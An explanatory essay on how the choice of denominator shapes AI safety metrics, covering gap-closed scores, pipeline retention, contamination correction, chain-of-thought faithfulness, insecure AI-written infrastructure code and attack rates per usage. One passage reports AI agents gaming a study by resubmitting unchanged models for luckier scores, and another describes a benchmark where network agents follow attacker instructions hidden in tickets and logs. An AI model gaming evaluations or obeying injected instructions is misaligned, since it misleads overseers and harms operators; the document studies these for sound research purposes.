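The upper limit of 0.9 keeps the denominator from falling below 0.1. It also excludes models that already behave well on at least 90% of the test, so the study provides little evidence about rare failures. A method that halves a failure rate of 50% may not halve one of 2%.

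The lower limit of 0.05 excludes tests that a model may fail because it lacks the necessary ability. Improving its score would then mean teaching it a skill rather than correcting its behaviour. The drawback is that the limit also excludes a model that really does misbehave more than 95% of the time.

The minimum of 25 samples rules out the noisiest scores, although the benchmarks averaged about 200 examples. The minimum also makes the study less relevant to failures that take a lot of resources to observe. Chen and colleagues note that some of these failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days.

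Among the models that passed, they chose the one with the most room for improvement. As a result, the ten problems use five different models, so closing a larger share of the gap for sycophancy than for deception doesn't show that sycophancy is easier to fix.

### Noise and the best of 150 methods

If a method leaves the score close to its baseline *b*, and the benchmark has *n* independent items, the standard error of the closed fraction is approximately:

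√(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*) / (1 − *b*) = √(*b* / (*n*(1 − *b*)))

| Baseline | 200 items | 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

With 200 items, one standard error is 7% of the gap at a baseline of 0.5 and 21% at a baseline of 0.9. At the higher baseline, a method with no effect would therefore appear to close at least a fifth of the gap about one time in six. With only 25 items, the study's rules would allow a standard error of almost 60% of the gap. These calculations treat the baseline as exact. If it came from a separate set of items of the same size, the standard errors would be about 40% larger.

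Noise matters more when researchers report the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best method for each problem with ideas from 28 human researchers. They warn that the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 methods truly closed 30% of the gap on four benchmarks, each with 200 items and a baseline of 0.5, the best would appear to close about 39% of the gap by luck. In practice the methods differ in quality, so the bias is probably smaller.

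Some agents tried to exploit this. Of the 39 methods the researchers flagged for cheating, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. On a benchmark the agents never saw, which is a fairer test, the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model for all ten problems.

The fraction of the gap closed also leaves out a method's side effects, such as a loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but each test had about 200 questions, so a method could pass with a drop of just under roughly 11 points. The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

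### A formula for ten problems at once

For larger models, the agents tried to reduce ten problems together. Most of the ten ratings were already close to their best value, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. Chen and colleagues averaged only the problems that improved, then multiplied by the share that improved:

score = (number improved / 10) × geometric mean of the closed fractions that are above zero

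This formula can penalise an improvement. If nine closed fractions are 0.5 and the tenth is zero, the score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If the tenth rises to 0.01, it enters the geometric mean and the score falls to 0.34. The tenth must reach about 0.17 for the score to return to 0.45.

The published results show that a single problem can have little effect on the score. The best accepted version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.6 out of 100. Its smallest improvement was 9.4%, on harmful uplift (giving users help that could cause harm), and without that improvement it would still have scored 21.4. The formula also treats a problem that gets worse the same as one that doesn't change. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any model that became significantly worse on any of the ten problems, and this rule protects against harm more than the score does.

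### Ceilings that move with the treatment

A treatment can change the ceiling a score is compared with, as well as the score itself. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which four AI agents work on a mathematics problem in turn, each normally seeing only the previous agent's output. The researchers inserted an error at the first stage, then tested whether showing the original problem to the three later agents helped the system recover. They measured retention, which is accuracy with the error divided by accuracy without it.

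Showing the problem to the later agents also helped some systems when there was no error. Bu and colleagues therefore calculated retention in two ways. The fixed version always divides by the original system's error-free accuracy, while the matched version divides by the error-free accuracy of the system with the same treatment. The table shows accuracies before and after the treatment, and retention after it.

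| Model | Accuracy without error | Accuracy with error | Fixed retention | Matched retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% to 86.7% | 20.8% to 60.0% | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% to 80.8% | 20.0% to 57.5% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% to 82.5% | 19.2% to 58.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% to 38.3% | 13.3% to 36.7% | 1.83 | 0.96 |

Qwen3-14B appears to recover completely by the fixed ratio, although the error still lowers its score by 27 points. The ratio is useful in practice for comparing the treated system with an error to the original system without one, but it is the wrong measure of how much damage from the error remains.

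Matched retention can mislead too. Llama-3.1-8B retains 96% of its accuracy, but only because its accuracy without the error is low. The same model scored 51.7% when it answered the problem in a single step. When Bu and colleagues showed the problem to two of Qwen3-14B's later agents instead of one, accuracy with the error rose from 53% to 60%, but matched retention fell from 0.76 to 0.69 because accuracy without the error rose proportionally more.

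A badly matched ceiling can produce absurd results. When Bu and colleagues added an inspector agent that could see the original problem, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7% despite the error. Dividing that score by the 6.7% from an error-free system with a different number of stages gives a retention of 6.25, while dividing it by the score of an error-free system of the same design gives 0.96.

On six other kinds of reasoning task, the treatment often didn't change the ceiling, which is accuracy without an error. In 22 of 48 comparisons, the treated and original systems got exactly the same items right in that condition, typically because both were already near 100%. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the treatment changed whether the answer was right on as many as 39 of 120 items. Total accuracy changed less, because gains and losses partly cancelled out. On a task about tracking swapped objects, for example,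 accuracy rose from 62.5% to 75%, a net gain of 15 items.

### Average gaps that cancel

The same kind of cancellation can make a method look successful when it has failed on every question. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) examined methods for correcting contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. These methods are meant to suppress memorised answers so that the model performs like a clean one that never saw the questions. Researchers usually judge them by the difference between the corrected and clean models' average scores, with zero as the target.

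Suppose the clean model has a 50% chance of solving each question. After correction, the contaminated model has an 80% chance on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. The averages are equal, so the gap is zero, but every question is wrong by 30 points. In general, if *u* is the average amount by which the corrected model's chances are too high, and *d* the average amount by which they are too low, counting zero for questions without that kind of error:

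gap between averages = |*u* − *d*|

average gap per question = *u* + *d*

The second measure is zero only if every question is restored. PGR can hide the same kind of difference. If a student and a ceiling model both score 80%, the student's PGR is 1, yet one model could be right and the other wrong on as many as 40% of the questions. This matters if the claim is that the two models behave alike, but not if the goal is only a high score.

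Hou and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 on half of the GSM8K test questions and sampled 50 answers to each of the 1,319 questions. For the LNE-blocking method, *u* was 0.104 and *d* was 0.084. The gap between these averages was only 0.021, but the average gap per question was 0.188.

A per-question average can also mislead, because the clean model never solved nearly a quarter of the questions, and a model that always answers wrongly matches it perfectly on those. Hou and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by the clean model's chance of solving them and weighted each group equally. The table converts their results into the share of the original gap that each method closed.

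| Method | Gap between averages | Gap per question | Gap per question, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNE-blocking | 94% | 50% | 10% |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 45% | 37% | 24% |
| RailCap | 76% | 57% | 41% |
| Always answering wrongly | 32% | 42% | −50% |

LNE-blocking is the best method by the usual measure, but it closes only a tenth of the grouped gap. Hou and colleagues designed both RailCap and the measure that favours it. However, the cancellation follows from arithmetic, and RailCap also beats the other methods on the simpler per-question gap.

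Taking the gap on each question before averaging creates another unreachable ceiling, because random errors no longer cancel and even a perfectly restored model would not score exactly zero. When Hou and colleagues compared two sets of 50 answers from the same clean model, the average gap per question was 0.041. Using 0.041 as the ceiling instead of zero raises the share of the per-question gap that RailCap closed from 57% to 64%. With only one answer per question in each set, the gap between the clean model's two sets was 0.190, about the same as the gap that remained after LNE-blocking.

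## Re-analyses: published findings that changed with the denominator

Researchers can overturn a published finding by dividing the same kind of score by a different denominator. One example concerns the faithfulness of chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This matters for safety because people who supervise a model may read its reasoning to check why it did something.

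### Dividing by letter bias

Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, so in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead measured how often models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have chosen its answer beforehand. Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on six of eight benchmarks. They concluded that models produce faithful reasoning only at a certain level of capability.

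Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of open models. They suspected that small models repeat their answers because they prefer a particular letter. In the original version of TruthfulQA, the correct option is always A, and Pythia DPO 70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, scored 100% without reasoning. It scored 26% after the researchers shuffled the options.

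To correct for this bias, they also asked each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time, and divided by how often the model chose the same letter:

normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

For the Pythia models, the original measure of unfaithfulness fell and then rose with size, as it had for Lanham and colleagues. Normalising it made this pattern much flatter and revealed a link with accuracy. The R² between accuracy and unfaithfulness, which is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, rose from 0.025 to 0.740. Bentham and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all.

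### Why the normalised score rises with accuracy

Much of this correlation could come from the denominator. Suppose a model answers every four-choice question correctly, with or without reasoning, so the numerator is 1. Shuffling the options leaves the correct one in the same position about a quarter of the time, so the model chooses the same letter on about a quarter of the questions. The denominator is then about 0.25, and the normalised score is about 4. With *k* options, the denominator is about 1/*k* and the score approaches *k*. The highest likely score therefore differs between four-option and five-option benchmarks.

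The same thing happens more gradually at lower accuracies. Suppose several models can solve some of the questions, answer A on the rest, and never change an answer after reasoning. On four-choice questions, the share of each model's answer letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled is then 1.25 minus its accuracy.

| Accuracy | Answers unchanged by reasoning | Letters unchanged by shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
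|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 75% | 100% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 100% | 100% | 25% | 4.00 |

Reasoning has no effect on any of these models, yet the most accurate one appears four times as unfaithful as the least accurate.

Bentham and colleagues plot the denominator but don't list its values, so we can only estimate its range from their tables. Llama 2 70B answered 92% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark, correctly in the original order and 93% after a shuffle, so it got at most 15% wrong in one or both orders. On the rest, its answer kept the same letter only if the correct option kept its position, which happens about a quarter of the time with four options. The denominator, the share of answers that kept the same letter, is therefore at most about 0.25 + 0.15, or 0.40. Reasoning left 91% of this model's answers unchanged, so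 its normalised score is at least about 2.3, or 3.6 if the denominator was exactly 0.25.

Pythia DPO 70M kept 99% of its answers on the same benchmark, and since it almost always chose the same letter, its normalised score is about 1. The small model looks slightly less faithful than the large one before normalising and much more faithful afterwards. Bentham and colleagues describe the small models' unfaithfulness as dropping, but under the published formula it drops only relative to the larger models' scores, because dividing by a share can never lower a score.

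### Spurious correlation of ratios

The statistician Karl Pearson warned in the 1890s that dividing two unrelated numbers by the same third number can produce ratios that are correlated. Suppose 500 AI products average about 10,000 jailbreak reports, 10,000 privacy complaints and 30 million users each, with standard deviations of 10% of those averages, and the three numbers are independent. In a simulation with these proportions, reports per user and complaints per user had a correlation of 0.53, because a product with unusually few users tends to have a high rate of both.

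If *V* is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean, the expected correlation between *x*/*z* and *y*/*z* is approximately:

*V*<sub>z</sub>² / √((*V*<sub>x</sub>² + *V*<sub>z</sub>²)(*V*<sub>y</sub>² + *V*<sub>z</sub>²))

In this example every *V* is 0.1, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.5. The two rates really are correlated, but that isn't evidence that jailbreaks and privacy problems have a common cause.

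Bentham and colleagues divided unfaithfulness, but not accuracy, by the letter term, so the faithfulness result is not quite Pearson's case. The problem is similar, though, because the letter term falls as accuracy rises. They report that larger models kept the same letter less often after a shuffle.

However, division can't be the whole explanation, because the R² with accuracy was even higher, at 0.862, when Bentham and colleagues used a measure with no denominator. They gave the model the options in one order with reasoning and in another order without it, then counted how often it chose the same option, whatever its letter. The table gives some of their results.

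| Model and benchmark | Accuracy with reasoning, different orders | Unchanged answers, same order | Unchanged answers, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M, ARC-Easy | 26% | 99% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC-Challenge | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B, ARC-Easy | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Llama 2 70B, LogiQA | 39% | 59% | 53% |

In the first four rows, the share of answers that stay the same in different orders almost equals the accuracy. This is expected if a model reliably gets some questions right, with or without reasoning, and picks at random on the rest. Its two answers then match on all of the first group and a quarter of the second, and its accuracy is the same sum. LogiQA is an exception because the model often gave the same wrong answer twice.

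This supports Bentham and colleagues' view that the measure mostly tracks accuracy, but it doesn't settle why. Lanham and colleagues had suggested that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. If so, the link with accuracy is a real effect of capability. Alternatively, an accurate model may use its reasoning to reach an answer that it would also have reached by a shorter route. In either case, the model would give the same answer with and without the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

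Letter bias can't explain all of the original finding either, because both teams also used addition problems, which have no answer letters. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers changed less often after reasoning, as did answers to easier problems. Of Bentham and colleagues' three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one changed its answers most. But a model that adds correctly with and without reasoning gives the same answer both times, so accuracy remains a possible explanation.

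Newer studies count different cases. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests faithfulness only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so gains in accuracy don't affect the result. It removes internal features that are active both with and without reasoning and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. Lanham and colleagues' measure would count all of these questions as evidence of unfaithfulness.

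Accuracy is still hard to separate from faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, 2026) compared automated measures with human labels of individual pieces of reasoning. Predicting that wrong answers have unfaithful reasoning gave an AUC of 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric, although an AI judge reached 0.782. This is the opposite of the pattern in the earlier studies, where more accurate models looked less faithful. Both results can hold, because this paper compares answers while the earlier studies compare models. But the human labels give little support for treating a model's accuracy as a sign that its reasoning is unfaithful.

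### Security findings per resource

Other results change when researchers divide a count by exposure, the amount of opportunity for the counted event to happen. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) tested AI-written infrastructure code, which specifies the servers, storage and networks a cloud provider should set up. Nine models in 12 configurations wrote code for 100 scenarios, and three automated scanners checked it for insecure settings, reporting 38,803 findings.

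Microsoft's small model phi3 had the fewest findings, so it looked safest by raw count. But it wrote almost no usable infrastructure, and only 5% of its files passed a validity check. Shaw estimates that phi3 had the highest rate of findings per resource (a declared component such as a storage bucket) of any configuration, 4.64 times that of Claude Opus 4.6.

This estimate comes from a regression with an offset:

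log(expected findings) = model effect + complexity effect + log(resources)

The full regression also lets the model effect differ between simple and complex scenarios. The last term, the offset, has a coefficient fixed at 1, so doubling the resources doubles the expected number of findings. The model effect therefore compares rates per resource. Without the offset, it would partly measure how much code each model writes. Shaw used a negative binomial regression, which allows the variance of the counts to exceed their mean. A Poisson model assumes the two are equal, but here the variance was 130 times the mean.

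Whether phi3 ranks worst also depends on how the rates are averaged. On complex scenarios, its mean rate per file was 4.33 findings per resource, the third lowest of the 12 configurations and slightly below Claude Opus 4.6's 4.38. Its median was also 4.33, but that was the second highest, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6. The identical mean and median suggest that only one or two phi3 files had any resources to count. If so, the published 95% interval of 3.12 to 6.89 for the ratio is probably much too narrow. Phi3's low count is not evidence of safety, but there is too little data to conclude that it writes the least secure code.

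An offset also assumes that the rate stays the same as files get larger. In Shaw's human-written comparison files, the rate fell from 4.51 findings per resource in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with at least 20. Shaw therefore compared AI and human code within groups of similarly sized files. The AI rate was 4.9 times the human rate for files with one resource and 1.4 times for the largest files, where the difference was not statistically significant. With the groups combined, every configuration's rate was between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human rate.

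The denominator depends on software too, because a program called a parser has to count the resources. The code came in four formats:

| Format | Findings per resource | Average resources counted per file |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 29.1 | 1.2 |
| CloudFormation | 18.7 | 0.9 |
| Terraform | 4.6 | 23.2 |
| ARM | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Kubernetes code appears six times as insecure as Terraform code when measured by findings per resource, but Shaw attributes the high rates for Kubernetes and CloudFormation to undercounted resources. A file with ten resources and 20 findings has a rate of 2 per resource. If the parser recognises only one of the ten resources, the calculated rate rises to 20.

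Shaw also describes errors in earlier versions of the analysis. A fault that replaced the resource counts with a constant turned a 14% decrease into an apparent increase of 2,528%. In another regression, GPT-4o appeared to become 14 times as vulnerable on simple tasks, but the regression had no offset and compared the model with a group that contained no data. The effect was not significant once Shaw corrected both problems.

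Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, re-analysed the released data and found that some scenarios asked for an insecure setting, such as a server with an open port. Shaw later counted 52 such scenarios out of 100, so some findings measured obedience to the request. Without those scenarios, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. But for scenarios that didn't mention security either way, the ratio was 4.01 by Shaw's classification and 2.50 by Chauhan's. The overall gap between AI and human code therefore holds up fairly well, but its size when nobody mentions security depends on how the scenarios are classified.

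### Leaving out failed runs

Shaw's earlier analysis also counted scenarios for which a model produced no file as having no vulnerabilities, which rewards a model for failing. The usual alternative is to exclude failed runs. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of AI agents that manage computer networks. The agents read tickets and logs in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The main score divides unsafe actions by completed runs, and a separate score divides invalid outputs by attempted runs.

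The treatment of invalid outputs made little difference to the overall rate. With a safety warning in the prompt, the agents took 61 unsafe actions in 238 completed attack runs, a rate of 25.6%. Two more runs gave invalid outputs. Counting both as safe would give 25.4%, and counting both as unsafe would give 26.3%. Both came from Mistral-7B, so the range for that model is wider, from 8.8% to 11.3%.

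When failures are common, excluding them can change which system looks safer, as in this invented example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted runs | 100 | 100 |
| Failed runs | 0 | 40 |
| Unsafe actions | 20 | 15 |
| Unsafe share of completed runs | 20% | 25% |
| Unsafe share of attempted runs | 20% | 15% |

A re-analysis of these results would show that the ranking changes with the denominator, but not which denominator is right, because that depends on what the operator does after a failure. If the operator gives up, System B takes an unsafe action on 15% of tasks, but it safely completes only 45 tasks, compared with 80 for System A. If the operator retries each failed task until a run finishes, and each try has the same chances, System B ends with an unsafe action on 25% of tasks, and System A is better on both safety and usefulness.

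A developer who plans to fix the failures needs to know whether those runs would have been unsafe. If all 40 had been, System B's rate would be 55%. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by repairing the outputs. Shayoni and colleagues did this when an agent chose a usable tool but made an error such as writing the device name in the wrong format, and they scored the repaired output like any other.

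### Dividing attack reports by usage

The natural measure of a deployed model's exposure is how much people use it, but that figure is rarely public. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected attacks from incident databases and research papers. Because raw counts could single out common models instead of vulnerable ones, they adjusted the counts by a usage index, scaled from 0 to 1, that combines software package downloads, model downloads, downloads of Docker containers (packaged software) and citations. Leaving out any one of these proxies moved the five highest-ranked models by at most one place.

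That check shows that no single proxy determines the top of the ranking, but it can't detect an error that all the proxies share. For example, people who use a closed model through a website don't download it, so the model could have hundreds of millions of users and few downloads of any kind. Dividing by an index at or near 0 would also make a little-used model's adjusted count undefined or huge.

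Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, even for open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the totals, especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers adds only one download to the count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that raw download counts on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, were disproportionately high for models from before 2023, because outdated software keeps loading them without using them. Dividing by these counts would make old models look safer than they are.

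Suppose an old model has 50 reported attacks and 10 million downloads, and a new one has 30 reported attacks and 2 million downloads. The rates are 5 and 15 per million, so the old model looks three times as safe. If automated software made 80% of the old model's downloads and none of the new one's, excluding those downloads raises the old model's rate to 25 per million, and the new model looks safer.

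*Economies of Open Intelligence* still calls filtered downloads the most reliable measure of adoption, and *The ATOM Report* found that downloads correlate strongly with all other available usage data. But a strong correlation across many models can hide large errors for individual ones, and a fivefold error was enough to reverse the ranking in this example. The number of reports also depends on how closely researchers examine each model, which no download count can correct for.
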